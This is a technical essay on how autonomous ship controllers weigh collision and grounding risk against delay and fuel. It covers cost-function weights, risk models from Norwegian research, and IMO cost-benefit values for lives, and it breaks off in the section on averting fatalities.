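The team tested the system in the Trondheimsfjord in October 2017. Their 8.45-metre boat met a converted lifeboat that held a steady course at about five knots. In the seven encounters they report, the closest distance between the two ranged from 101 to 232 metres. The boat didn't always make the preferred manoeuvre under the rules. In one head-on encounter it turned to port and passed 198 metres away, and in one crossing it went ahead of the lifeboat instead of behind it, at a distance of 214 metres. It left extra room in both cases, as one would expect from the cost function.

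The boat's track wobbled in one encounter, probably because of radar noise. Eriksen and colleagues suggest a higher transition weight as a remedy, but this would also make the boat slower to respond when another vessel really did turn. In the crossing from port, the boat slowed down and ran parallel to the lifeboat, although it could have sped up and passed ahead. The benefit of passing ahead lay more than 55 seconds away, and the cost function gives no weight to anything beyond that horizon.

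The formula also allows a separate weight for each vessel, for instance by type or size, but the team set all of these to 1 for simplicity. This is reasonable for a trial with a lifeboat, but on a merchant ship it would give a crowded ferry the same weight as a drifting buoy.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a smaller, invented example, a ship can hold its course, make a small turn or make a large turn. Each option has a delay cost and a proximity cost, which is higher the closer the ship comes to another vessel. The weight on delay is 1.

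| Manoeuvre | Delay | Proximity | Total with proximity weight 0.5 | Total with proximity weight 1 | Total with proximity weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0 | 0.8 | **0.40** | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Small turn | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.475 | **0.65** | 1.00 |
| Large turn | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.75 | **0.80** |

The lowest total in each column is in bold. The ship holds its course at a proximity weight of 0.5, makes the small turn at 1 and makes the large turn at 2. The choice switches at weights of about 0.67 and 1.33. A designer can change the weight between those two values without affecting this encounter, but a very small change across either one alters the manoeuvre. A test that covers only a few encounters can therefore miss the effect of a new setting.

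Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice. If the designer multiplies both by ten, so that delay has a weight of 10 and proximity 20, the totals in the last column become 16, 10 and 8, and the large turn still has the lowest total. A proximity weight of 2 can therefore be judged high or low only relative to the weight on delay.

The ratio of the weights determines how much delay the ship will accept to reduce the proximity cost. Suppose one unit of delay is ten minutes. With a proximity weight of 2, the ship will accept up to two minutes of delay to reduce the proximity cost by 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, it will accept only half a minute. Whoever sets the weights is therefore deciding how long the ship will delay its owner to protect other people, even if they think of the job as tuning.

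Changing the units changes this rate even if the weights stay the same. If an engineer changes the software to measure delay in minutes, the small turn's delay becomes 3 and the large turn's becomes 7. With weights of 1 and 2, the totals are now 1.6 for holding course, 3.7 for the small turn and 7.1 for the large turn, so the ship holds its course instead of making the large turn as before. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer would have to cut the delay weight to 0.1.

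The published formulas have the same weakness. Branching-course MPC measures distance from the track in metres, so switching to kilometres would divide the penalty for straying by a thousand. In scenario-based MPC, entering relative speed in knots instead of metres per second would multiply the collision cost by almost four. The rule penalty would stay the same, so the ship would break the COLREGs more readily to avoid a close pass. Anyone who publishes or inspects a set of weights therefore also needs the units and definition of each term.

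The weights in a cost function set how its terms trade off against each other, but comparing the harms themselves also requires a model of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Without such a model, a proximity cost of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of a collision or number of deaths.

### Rewards, and rules mixed with missions

Some later work has replaced the fixed list of simulated manoeuvres with learned behaviour, but it still has to balance competing aims. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in a simulator and after each one receives a numerical reward, which is equivalent to a cost with the sign reversed. It gradually learns which actions earn the most reward over time.

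Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, trained a neural network in this way to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker. They built the COLREGs into the reward, which requires deciding how much reward a ship should lose for breaking a rule compared with falling behind on its way to its destination. They tested the tanker in a simulated calm sea, including in 18 standard encounters with several ships, and report that it reached its destination, avoided collisions and obeyed the rules in every test.

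With MPC, an engineer can change a weight and immediately rerun the same encounter. A trained network normally has to be retrained to change the balance, because the reward shaped its behaviour during training. The network also has no separate number for delay or danger that an inspector could look up. The choice of training encounters acts as another set of weights, because the network learns to do well on average and a rare kind of encounter contributes little to that average.

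Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, avoid retraining by keeping the rules out of the learning. Their small robotic boats work in teams to search for swimmers in distress. The boats' rescue behaviour evolves in simulation, where software keeps the neural networks that do best over thousands of missions, varies them and tests them again. Engineers write two other behaviours by hand, one that follows the COLREGs and one that keeps each boat inside its operating area. During a mission, all these behaviours score every course and speed, and each boat takes the option with the highest weighted total.

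In one set of simulations, four rescue boats worked among eight others that got in their way. The researchers shifted the balance from rescue towards the COLREGs in steps of 10%, ran 50 missions at each step and counted the swimmers rescued and the near misses, when boats came within 4 metres of each other. Among the best settings, those that rescued more swimmers also had more near misses. This trade-off depends partly on how capable the boats are. With a simpler rescue behaviour that the team had designed by hand, it had disappeared after 200 seconds, because a single setting was best on both counts.

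The researchers had to run these missions to find out what each setting meant. Nobody can tell from a balance of, for example, 70% rescue and 30% COLREGs how many near misses the team is accepting for each extra swimmer rescued. A merchant ship's weights for delay and proximity have the same problem, and the outcomes that matter for a merchant ship are much too rare to count in 50 voyages.

On a real river, Gonzalez and colleagues added a safety filter that could override the controls if a collision was imminent. In each of the three trials with eight boats and evolved behaviour, three or four boats left the operating area. The researchers explain that the rescue behaviour could outweigh the instruction to stay inside, and suggest giving that instruction more weight. Some boats also came within 4 metres of each other, although the filter's safe zone started at 13 metres. These were small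 craft in an area of 100 by 60 metres, so we can infer little about cargo ships from the distances. But the trials do show that a strong enough competing aim can override a weighted rule.

### When ships with different settings meet

In the examples so far, each controller has had its own settings and the other vessels have mostly kept their course. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) examines what happens when several autonomous ships with different settings meet. The study was for a Swedish Transport Administration programme run by the organisation Lighthouse. Most of the simulations used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a tool that the marine technology company Wärtsilä is developing to advise human officers. The researchers let AIM steer by itself, which Wärtsilä does not yet intend it to do. Some runs combined AIM with SHIPMAN, SEAMADE's simulator, which has simpler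 rules.

The researchers mainly varied three things:

- how long before the closest approach the software reacts
- the size of the "safety domain", the area around the ship that the software tries to keep clear
- which of the two programs steers each ship.

The first two are thresholds rather than weights, but they affect the same trade-off. In scenario-based MPC, too, the safe distance determines where the risk factor starts to count.

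The reaction time changed the kind of manoeuvre as well as its size. For one ship that had to give way, the researchers tested reaction times of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes, and the software's suggestions were inconsistent. Human practice also varies. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of Norwegian AIS data in which ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 1.2 kilometres apart, with a wide spread around both figures.

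When two ships had safety domains of different sizes, one ship's turn could set off a chain of reactions. In one crossing, the give-way ship had a small domain and the stand-on ship, which should have kept its course and speed, had a large one. The give-way ship's assessment of the danger wavered before it turned to starboard. That turn took it into the path of the stand-on ship's domain, so the stand-on ship turned to starboard too. The give-way ship then turned back to port and in effect chased the stand-on ship.

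The settings also affected the choice between collision and grounding. A ship met another head-on with shallow water to starboard. In one run it turned to port, away from the shallows, and broke the head-on rule. With other settings it turned to starboard as the rule requires, and the software made room by shrinking the safety domain the operator had chosen. With a fishing boat also in the way, the software shrank the domain further and the ship passed about 260 metres from the shallows, although the charted position of a shoal can be wrong by more than 500 metres.

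AIM also has no memory of an encounter. Once it revises the route, it treats the new route as the plan and reassesses the danger from scratch. When two ships do this at the same time, each ship's turn can trigger a new calculation on the other, and the researchers warn that the calculations may loop without finding a solution.

All this makes autonomous ships hard for others to predict. An officer on a nearby ship can see an autonomous ship's course and speed but not its reaction time or safety domain. Even two ships with the same software may act at different moments and turn in different directions. The officer may then respond to a manoeuvre that the software is about to replace.

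Weber and colleagues also ran the software on three encounters, each with three ships, that human participants had handled in an earlier project. The humans' tracks were orderly, even though people interpret the COLREGs differently. The software's tracks were orderly with some settings and erratic with others.

In this comparison, the researchers judged the tracks by eye and didn't count near misses. Most of the evidence comes from one unfinished product whose code they could not inspect, and they accept that coding errors may explain some of the behaviour. A mature system might do much better, but the test conditions were easy, with calm water, good visibility and almost perfect AIS data. A group that included Johansen tested MPC with real radar in 2019 and found that AIS data were not always accurate, especially while other vessels were manoeuvring. The study is therefore good evidence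 that settings can change how ships interact, but weak evidence about how often this would cause trouble at sea.

Weber and colleagues call for common standards and for tests of autonomous ships against human crews. Giving every ship the same settings would probably help, but it wouldn't be enough. In one overtaking run, both ships used AIM's recommended safety domains. The overtaken ship should have kept its course and speed, but when the passing ship came inside its domain, it turned towards that ship.

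## How risk models bring collision and grounding into the cost function

Safety domains and proximity penalties both measure how close a ship comes to a hazard. Distance is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of potential harm. A ship that runs onto a mudbank may only have to wait for the next tide, while one that hits a rock ledge could damage its hull and fuel tanks. A controller that uses only distance gives the same penalty for passing 300 metres from either one. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and their partners have been trying to include in the cost function an estimate of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

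### What distance leaves out

Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen distinguish two kinds of grounding in *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023). In a powered grounding, a ship with working machinery runs aground because of a navigational error. In a drifting grounding, the machinery fails and the wind and current carry the ship ashore. They note that work on obstacle avoidance covers only powered groundings.

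Whether a disabled ship runs aground depends on its drift speed and direction as well as its distance from shore. Suppose a ship loses power 600 metres from the shore and needs 15 minutes to restart its engine. If it drifts towards the land at half a metre per second, it has 20 minutes and restarts in time. At one metre per second, it has 10 minutes and runs aground. If the wind blows off the land, it drifts out to sea.

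Ingrid Bouwer Utne, a professor of marine safety and risk at NTNU and a former operations officer on Norwegian frigates, argues that autonomous ships need to account for risk explicitly. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying*, she says that many in control engineering and AI already use the distance between vessels as a risk factor, but that ships can also run aground, catch fire, capsize or sink. She would like ships to speed up or slow down based on risk models that use several factors, such as the weather forecast.

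The article discusses her argument alongside the collision of the frigate Helge Ingstad with the tanker TS Sola near Bergen in November 2018. The collision tore a gash almost 50 metres long in the frigate and injured seven of the 137 people aboard. The tanker, which was full of crude oil, was only scratched. The frigate's officer of the watch had not realised that the tanker was moving, and an operator at the traffic centre ashore had forgotten to plot the frigate's course.

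This accident supports only part of Utne's case. A risk model that relied on the officer's mistaken belief would have shown little danger, while a simple distance alarm with a correct radar track could have warned him. Utne claims only that better decision support could have made such misunderstandings less likely. The accident is better evidence that a risk model should consider consequences as well as distance. A collision between a crowded frigate and a laden tanker can cause anything from scratches to mass deaths and severe coastal pollution, and distance can't distinguish these outcomes because it is zero in all of them.

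Utne also criticises engineers for often spending a long time on the control algorithms and bringing in risk analysis late. By then the cost function probably already exists, and a risk analyst can do little more than comment on it. Her own projects begin with the risk analysis and develop the algorithms from it.

### From a list of hazards to a cost function

The first stage of that work is a framework that Utne, Rokseth and colleagues present in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*. It starts with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent, map which parts of the system command which others, and work out how each command could be unsafe. A command might be missing, come at the wrong time, last too long or too short, or be wrong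 for the situation. They then look for the causes of each of these problems.

This produces a long list in words, which a controller can't use. Utne and colleagues turn the list into a Bayesian belief network, a graph of linked variables that yields the probabilities of events from what the ship observes. Each link has a table of probabilities. For example, a ship's sensors might detect a crossing vessel late 2% of the time in clear weather and 10% of the time in fog. The crossing might end in a collision 1% of the time after late detection and 0.01% of the time otherwise. Combining these probabilities gives about 3 collisions per 10,000 crossings in clear weather and 11 in fog, so when the ship detects fog, the estimated collision risk of the same crossing at the same distance more than triples.

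The framework focuses on the causes of hazardous events because its purpose is to prevent them. That helps a controller predict these events, but is little help in estimating how severe each would be.

In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023), Simon Blindheim and colleagues wrote a controller's cost function directly from an STPA hazard analysis, without using a network. The controller is an MPC system that keeps a ship off the shallows. They first rewrote the safety requirements as inequalities, such as "the distance to the nearest shallow water must exceed the minimum". They then scored each inequality from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores.

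| Requirement | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimum distance from shallow water | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Keep an extra margin in case propulsion fails | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Allow for wind blowing towards the shallows | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |

Each requirement became a cost term of the form

cost = a × e^(−b × margin)

where the margin is how far the ship is from breaking the requirement. The cost rises ever more steeply as the margin shrinks. Requirements with higher products started with higher values of *a* and *b*, and the researchers then adjusted these in simulation until the ship behaved as they wanted.

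The method gives a designer a documented reason for each term, which earlier cost functions often lacked. But its treatment of consequences is thin. The analysis excluded loss of life and pollution, so severity enters only as a score out of 10. Multiplying such scores also gives odd results. A minor breach of the safety margin with severity 2, likelihood 9 and detection 6 would score 108, the same as the basic requirement not to run aground. Blindheim and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may weaken the connection between the multiplied scores and the final weights.

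The researchers tested the controller in a simulated area of 9 square kilometres near the Norwegian island of Giske. It planned 20 minutes ahead and computed each plan in well under a second. The first cost term alone was enough to bend the route around an obstacle. The second pushed the ship further out, but adjusting the first could have done the same. The wind term had the highest product but little effect on the track, because of the wind's direction relative to the ship's heading. The simulations included no other vessels, and the researchers judged the routes by eye. All three terms came from a risk analysis but still depended on distance to the shallows.

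### Choosing engines and speed as well as course

Thomas Johansen and Utne developed the network approach into a working controller in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022). In supervisory risk control, the ship's own software estimates the risk during the voyage and uses the estimate in its decisions. The motivation, according to Johansen's thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), is that existing ship control systems are very good at optimising efficiency and cost but often cannot assess safety.

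The controller weighs a risk measure from a Bayesian belief network against operating cost. It can change the ship's active machinery, control mode and target speed. Johansen and Utne report that in the case study it chose the optimum combination for keeping the ship under safe control along a route in changing conditions. That optimum depends on how the designers balanced risk against cost, so the result shows that the method can make these choices, but not that the balance was right.

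Adding these options matters because a ship can often become safer without changing course. If a ship has two engines, either of which can power it alone, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in the next hour, running both instead of one cuts the chance of losing power from one in 1,000 to one in a million, provided the failures are independent. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, so the real benefit would be smaller. Running the second engine burns more fuel, but near a lee shore, where the wind blows towards the land, it may still be cheaper than a detour.

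Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen combined the choice of machinery with the choice of route. Their planner moves the waypoints and selects a machinery mode for each stretch. Its cost function counts fuel, deviation from the planned arrival time and the risk of a drifting grounding, which it calculates as

grounding risk = probability of grounding × cost per grounding

To find the probability of grounding, the planner divides the time ahead into short intervals, for instance of 30 seconds, and estimates the chance in each that the ship loses propulsion and drifts ashore before power returns. A ship can run aground only once, so the planner counts each interval's chance only for cases where the ship has not already grounded. With a 1% chance in each of two intervals, the total is 1.99%, because the second chance applies to only 99% of cases.

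Here the consequence of grounding is a single cost, so it is easy to compare with fuel. At an assumed $20 million per grounding, cutting the probability by one in 100,000 is worth $200 of fuel. But if the same figure applied along the whole coast, the planner would assign the same cost to drifting onto sand as to drifting onto rocks beside a nature reserve.

In simulations of a difficult passage, the planned routes were more efficient than those of selected earlier methods. The researchers also judged the routes closer to how human navigators would handle a ship near the shallows. This is encouraging, although human practice is a limited standard if the aim is to run aground less often than humans do.

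### How the Kristiansund planner scores a route

The planner that Gezer and colleagues demonstrated in the approach to Kristiansund estimates both the probability of each hazardous event and how severe it would be. Earlier planners of this type, including one by the same team, used only the probability.

For each point on a candidate route, the network estimates what could happen if the ship passed there, on that heading and at the predicted time. The inputs describe three things:

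- the encounter with another vessel: how close the two will pass, how soon, and at what relative speed
- the waterway: its depth, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the traffic, and whether the ship is heading for the shallows
- the environmental conditions

The network condenses each group into a rating between "negligible" and "critical". It then estimates whether the ship could still escape by means other than the planner, how likely a collision or grounding is, and how severe each would be given the rescue resources nearby.

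Some of the inputs are coarse. The network sorts depths of up to 200 metres into five equal bins, so water 7 metres deep counts the same as water 39 metres deep. It therefore has to rely more on the ship's heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle. When several vessels are near, the planner considers only the one that will pass closest, so a second ferry just behind the first adds nothing to the danger it calculates.

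Filling in the network's probability tables by hand would be laborious, so Gezer and colleagues generated them from a formula. Each input has a weight, for how strongly it affects the result, and a variance, for how uncertain that effect is. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, did not calibrate the network with accident data, and suggest that a more systematic survey of experts could improve the numbers. Until then, the network's probabilities are useful for comparing one place with another, but they are not accident rates for the harbour. The network's weights matter as much as those in the cost function, because they determine the level of danger that enters the cost function.

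Each of the five severity levels has a number, or consequence weight:

| Level | Outcome | Consequence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or light contact without damage | 0 |
| Marginal | Cosmetic damage; the voyage continues | 4 |
| Moderate | Damage to hull, propeller or rudder; at most minor injuries | 16 |
| Critical | Breached hull, lost propulsion, serious injuries or a small fuel spill; the ship needs a tug | 64 |
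| Catastrophic | Loss of life, loss of the vessel or a large oil spill in the harbour | 256 |

Each level above marginal counts four times as much as the one below, so one catastrophic accident equals four critical ones or 64 marginal ones. The planner would therefore accept one death to avoid more than 64 accidents with scratched paint. The researchers describe the weights as design parameters, and few people would choose that ratio if it were presented to them in terms of deaths and scratched paint.

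This single scale combines harm to people, the environment and the vessel, so losing an empty ship counts as much as an accident that also kills ten people and spills oil across the harbour. With a separate scale for each, the planner would add up the expected weights and divide by the sum of the highest weights. If the three scales had equal weights, an accident that was catastrophic only for people would score a third instead of 1, so splitting the scale without adjusting anything else would give deaths less weight in the planner's decisions.

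To get one number for a hazardous event, the planner multiplies the probability of each level by its weight, adds the results and divides by the largest weight. Suppose that for a grounding at some point the probabilities of the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, are 0.9, 0.06, 0.03, 0.009 and 0.001. The sum is

0.06 × 4 + 0.03 × 16 + 0.009 × 64 + 0.001 × 256 = 1.552

and dividing by 256 gives about 0.0061. The planner combines the scores for grounding and collision into a risk index between 0 and 1:

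risk index = 1 − (1 − grounding score) × (1 − collision score)

If both scores are 0.0061, the risk index is about 0.012. The formula treats the two events as independent, although fog, for instance, makes both more likely.

The cost of each straight leg of the route is then

cost = 0.1 × length + 0.9 × 100 × accumulated risk + 0.6 × turn penalty

Accumulated risk is the average risk index along the leg multiplied by its length in metres. The turn penalty discourages zigzags. The planner also rejects any leg on which a sampled point has a risk index above the risk acceptance limit of 0.15. It can therefore reject a long leg with a short dangerous stretch even if the average risk is low, but it samples at most three points per leg and can miss the point of highest risk.

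The planner finds routes by scattering random points over the navigable water and joining them into a tree. It connects each new point to the branch that reaches it at the lowest cost, then checks whether going through the new point would lower the cost of reaching nearby points. It stores the network's full results at every point, so an operator can later check whether the risk of grounding or collision made the planner avoid a place.

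Evaluating the network takes almost all the computing time. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, and a new plan had to be ready within 16.7 seconds, the time the ship needs to cover 50 metres at 3 metres per second. That allowed about 88,000 calculations, enough for a tree of around 1,640 points, and the demonstration used up to 1,500. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points. If a richer network with separate severity scales took four times as long per calculation, the planner could use only half as many points, which would make its search for routes coarser.

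The simulation showed that the planner can work fast enough, but not that ships using it would have fewer accidents. Other vessels kept their course and speed, and the planner's own ship moved at a constant speed, so it could avoid danger only by steering around it. The planner also leaves out the COLREGs. It may pass a vessel on the side the rules forbid if it estimates a low risk there, and the collision-avoidance layer would then have to correct the plan. Gezer and colleagues propose adding the rules to the network, arguing that a manoeuvre other ships don't expect is dangerous even at a large distance.

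### What a risky metre costs

The published settings imply an exchange rate between danger and distance. Gezer and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from their formula by simple arithmetic. A risk-free metre costs 0.1. A metre at risk index *r* costs 0.1 + 90*r*, as much as

1 + 900*r*

risk-free metres. At 0.0061 that is about 6.5 metres, and at the acceptance limit of 0.15 it is 136. If a 100-metre stretch has a risk index of 0.012, the planner will accept a detour of up to about 1,090 extra metres to avoid it, or six minutes at the simulated speed. Turns have a price as well. A 45-degree turn, the sharpest the planner allows, costs as much as 75 risk-free metres.

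With this rate, an owner could at least discuss whether avoiding that stretch is worth six minutes. But the risk index is a score from an uncalibrated network, so nobody knows how many groundings avoiding it would prevent.

The acceptance limit of 0.15 also allows much more than a modest chance of minor trouble. A point where moderate damage was certain would score only 16/256, or 0.0625, so the limit by itself would allow a route on which the network predicted hull damage and minor injuries with certainty. It would also allow a 60% probability of a critical outcome, or a 15% probability of a catastrophic one, if every other outcome were negligible. The cost function would still steer the ship away from such places whenever a reasonable detour existed, and the network may never produce such high probabilities.

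Changing the consequence weights can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a designer thinks the planner gives too little weight to deaths and oil spills, and raises the catastrophic weight from 256 to 2,560. With the earlier grounding probabilities, the sum rises from 1.552 to 3.856. But the planner now divides the sum by 2,560 instead of 256, so the score falls from about 0.0061 to 0.0015. If grounding is the only danger, a metre there now counts as 2.4 risk-free metres instead of 6.5, and the planner allows riskier routes than before.

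This happens because the catastrophic level always has a weight of 1 after the division, whatever number the designer enters. Its contribution to the score stays at 0.001, while the contributions of all the other levels fall to a tenth of their previous values. This also makes the acceptance limit looser, since a critical accident that is certain to happen used to score 0.25, which was over the limit, and now scores 0.025.

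To get the intended effect, the designer must also raise the weight on accumulated risk from 100 to 1,000 and lower the limit from 0.15 to 0.015. The same metre then adds as much to the cost function as 14.6 risk-free metres. Dividing by the largest weight keeps the risk index between 0 and 1, but it also means that the designer cannot safely change a consequence weight on its own.

### Average harm and rare disasters

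The score for each event is an average, so frequent small accidents can score the same as rare, terrible ones. The grounding above, at place A, has an average weight of 1.552. A place B where the probability of moderate damage is 9.7% and nothing worse can happen has the same average weight, so the planner scores the two places equally. Many people would prefer place B, because nobody can die there.

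Gezer and colleagues mention several alternatives to the average. One is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Applied to the same consequence weights, it gives:

| Measure | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 83.2 | 16 |

Place A looks about five times as bad as place B when the measure uses the worst 1% of outcomes. With the worst 10%, the two places are equal again, because fewer than 10% of outcomes at place B involve any harm and exactly 10% do at place A. The choice of percentage can therefore reverse a decision about the route. The measure still depends on the consequence weights.

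Whether a ship *should* give extra weight to rare disasters is disputable. If an owner of a thousand ships minimises average harm, and the weights are right, total harm will be lowest in the long run. Any other rule accepts more total harm to avoid the worst cases. But a fishing village doesn't experience the fleet average. It can recover from many small spills, though one large spill may destroy its livelihood for good. A designer could also account for this by giving large spills a higher consequence weight. That seems more transparent than replacing average harm with another measure, because it shows the reason for the extra caution.

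In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of risk measure influenced the path that an unmanned surface vehicle planned as it followed an underwater vehicle. They tested three measures in simulations and in trials in the Trondheimsfjord: expected economic loss, individual risk (the chance that a particular person comes to harm) and the probability of a hazardous event.

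A made-up choice between three routes shows how this can happen. The first passes a sandbank with a few bathers, the second crosses a rowing course, and the third runs beside a deserted reef.

| Route | Chance of an accident | Loss per accident | Expected loss | Chance that the most exposed person dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbank | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | **$50** | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rowing course | **1 in 10,000** | $3 million | $300 | 1 in 20,000 |
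| Reef | 1 in 2,000 | $400,000 | $200 | **1 in 2,000,000** |

Each measure selects a different route. A controller that minimises the probability of an accident crosses the rowing course, where an accident is least likely but would be most likely to kill someone. One that minimises expected loss takes the sandbank route, and one that minimises individual risk takes the reef route, which puts the owner's vehicle in more danger. The choice of measure therefore determines whose interests count, even before anyone assigns weights to them.

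Researchers have not settled on a measure of risk. Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, argues that a suitable measure would have to cover immediate and long-term risk, combine information about place and time, and account for uncertainty. It would also have to work for the control system and help human supervisors understand the situation.

Uncertainty is a particular problem for measures that emphasize disasters, because catastrophic outcomes are the rarest and their probabilities are the hardest to estimate. If the true probability of a catastrophe at place A were 0.003 instead of 0.001, with the difference taken from the negligible level, the average weight would rise by a third, but the average of the worst 1% would rise by almost half. The Kristiansund network does not show how far off its probabilities might be, so a planner using either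 measure would treat a guess and a well-founded estimate alike.

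## Pricing lives, oil spills, cargo and delay

A risk model can take its consequence weights from regulators' work instead of an engineer's guess. Regulators have compared deaths, oil spills and money for more than twenty years when deciding which safety rules are worth their cost. The IMO's method, Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), expresses most harms in dollars. A controller that used the same values could add accident risk directly to the cost of fuel and delay.

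### How regulators judge whether a rule is worth its cost

The United Kingdom proposed FSA in 1993, and the IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IACS is the international association of classification societies. An assessment has five steps:

- identify the hazards
- estimate the risks
- devise options for reducing them
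- compare the costs and benefits of each option
- recommend which options to adopt.

IACS lists about two dozen studies that governments and industry bodies have sent to the IMO, on subjects such as electronic charts, fires on vehicle ferries and the flooding of bulk carriers. It credits the studies of the 2000s with making bulk carriers safer. None of the listed studies is about autonomous ships.

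Prices matter only for risks that fall between two limits. In *Risk Based Decision Making*, Motrøen and Wentworth (2004) explain that a risk above the upper limit must be reduced whatever the cost, while a risk below the lower limit is negligible. Between the limits, a measure is worth adopting if its benefits exceed its costs. In their illustrative example, a client will accept an average of no more than 200 tonnes of crude oil in the sea per year, but the estimate for the area is 292 tonnes. The client must therefore adopt enough measures, such as escort tugs or tankers with a second propulsion system, to get below 200 tonnes, and then adopts any further measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

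FSA is a method for writing regulations. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposes adding a paragraph to clarify this, because people often mistake FSA for a risk assessment technique. An FSA study considers a generic ship, whereas a controller has to make decisions for a particular ship in a specific situation. A designer would therefore use FSA's monetary values but not the rest of its procedure.

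None of the controllers discussed so far is known to use FSA values. Their designers chose the weights by judgement and tuning. Other manufacturers may use FSA values in unpublished software.

With such values, the cost function would take the form

total cost = fuel + value of time + (chance of grounding × loss per grounding) + (chance of collision × loss per collision)

Every term is in dollars, so every weight is 1, and switching from hours to minutes no longer changes the ship's behaviour, provided the engineer also converts the price per hour to a price per minute. But the chances must be real probabilities, because multiplying $20 million by an uncalibrated network's score doesn't give a meaningful dollar amount.

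A designer who didn't want to use money could still borrow the ratios between harms from the guidelines' example scale, which counts a minor injury as 0.01 of a death, a severe injury as 0.1, and an accident with multiple deaths as 10. Each step is ten times the one before, whereas each step above "marginal" in the Kristiansund planner is only four times the one before. The scale also puts the total loss of a ship in the same row as ten deaths, which would be strange to build into a controller. Germany and IACS want the word "example" in bold and underlined so that nobody treats the scale as a standard.

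### The value of preventing a fatality

The price of a life in FSA is the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the most a safety measure should cost for each death it is expected to prevent. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, stresses that the VPF values small reductions in risk to many people and does not put a price on any particular person. For example, a measure that lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 1,000 for each of 100 people over ten years prevents one "statistical fatality".

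Older studies valued a life by the earnings that society loses when somebody dies, but this treats a retired person's life as worth almost nothing, and few economists now defend it. Other studies measure what people would pay for more safety. The IMO uses a third approach, based on quality of life, which starts from the idea that people could have spent the money for safety on other things, including their health.

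The approach combines income and life expectancy in one index:

index = income^w × life expectancy^(1 − w)

Here *w* is the share of life that people spend in economic activity. If *w* is 0.1, a 1% gain in life expectancy makes up for a 9% loss of income, because (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9. A safety measure is worth its cost as long as the index doesn't fall.

Suppose a measure prevents one death in a group of 1,000 people, who earn $40,000 a year, have a life expectancy of 80 years and have on average 40 years left. The 40 years saved come to 0.04 years per person, or 0.05% of a lifetime. That is worth 0.45% of income, or $180 a year. Over 40 years and 1,000 people, the total is $7.2 million. The general formula is

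VPF = (income × life expectancy / 4) × (1 − w) / w

Raising *w* from one tenth to one eighth lowers the result to $5.6 million, so a small disagreement about how much of life counts as work changes the price by more than a fifth.

For many years the IMO valued a life at $3 million, which it calculated from 1998 data. Spouge and Skjong repeated the calculation with 2012 data, averaged over the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and got about $7 million. They recommended testing conclusions with values from $4 million to $8 million. In 2024 Germany and IACS supported a Norwegian proposal to raise the IMO's figure, and suggested $8.7 million based on 2019 data. This value also covers the injuries and illness that usually accompany fatal accidents. For deaths alone, they proposed half as much, $4.35 million.

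The IMO has since approved revised guidelines with an updated threshold, according to *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, a summary of the December 2024 meeting by the classification society DNV. DNV doesn't give the new figure, which is probably about $8.7 million.

The change could alter a controller's decisions. Suppose a turn costs $50 in time and fuel and lowers the chance of one death by one in 100,000. That reduction is worth $30 at $3 million per life, so the ship would hold its course, but at $8.7 million it is worth $87, so the ship would turn. The guidelines call for updating the value every year, but the IMO kept the 1998 figure into the 2020s. Because a ship can stay in service for 25 years or more, somebody would also have to update the value in its software.

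Other transport authorities value a life very differently. In 2012 dollars, Spouge and Skjong found values of $9.1 million for American roads, $4.5 million for Norwegian roads and $2.8 million for British roads and railways, while values for roads in EU countries ranged from $0.1 million to $4.3 million. Some of this variation reflects national income. If values at sea varied in the same way, a seafarer from a poor country would count for less than a passenger from a rich one, even on the same ship. A single worldwide value avoids this, and basing it on OECD incomes makes it higher than a world average would be.

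The value is also the same for every death. Health services often count the years of healthy life lost instead, which would give more weight to a boat full of schoolchildren than to one full of pensioners. A controller at sea can rarely tell the two apart, and it's not obvious that it should treat them differently if it could.

### Counting the savings from a safety measure

FSA has two ways of comparing a measure with the VPF. The gross cost of averting a fatality is the cost of the measure divided by the number of deaths it prevents. To get the net cost, the analyst subtracts other savings, such as avoided repairs and cargo losses, from the cost of the measure before dividing.

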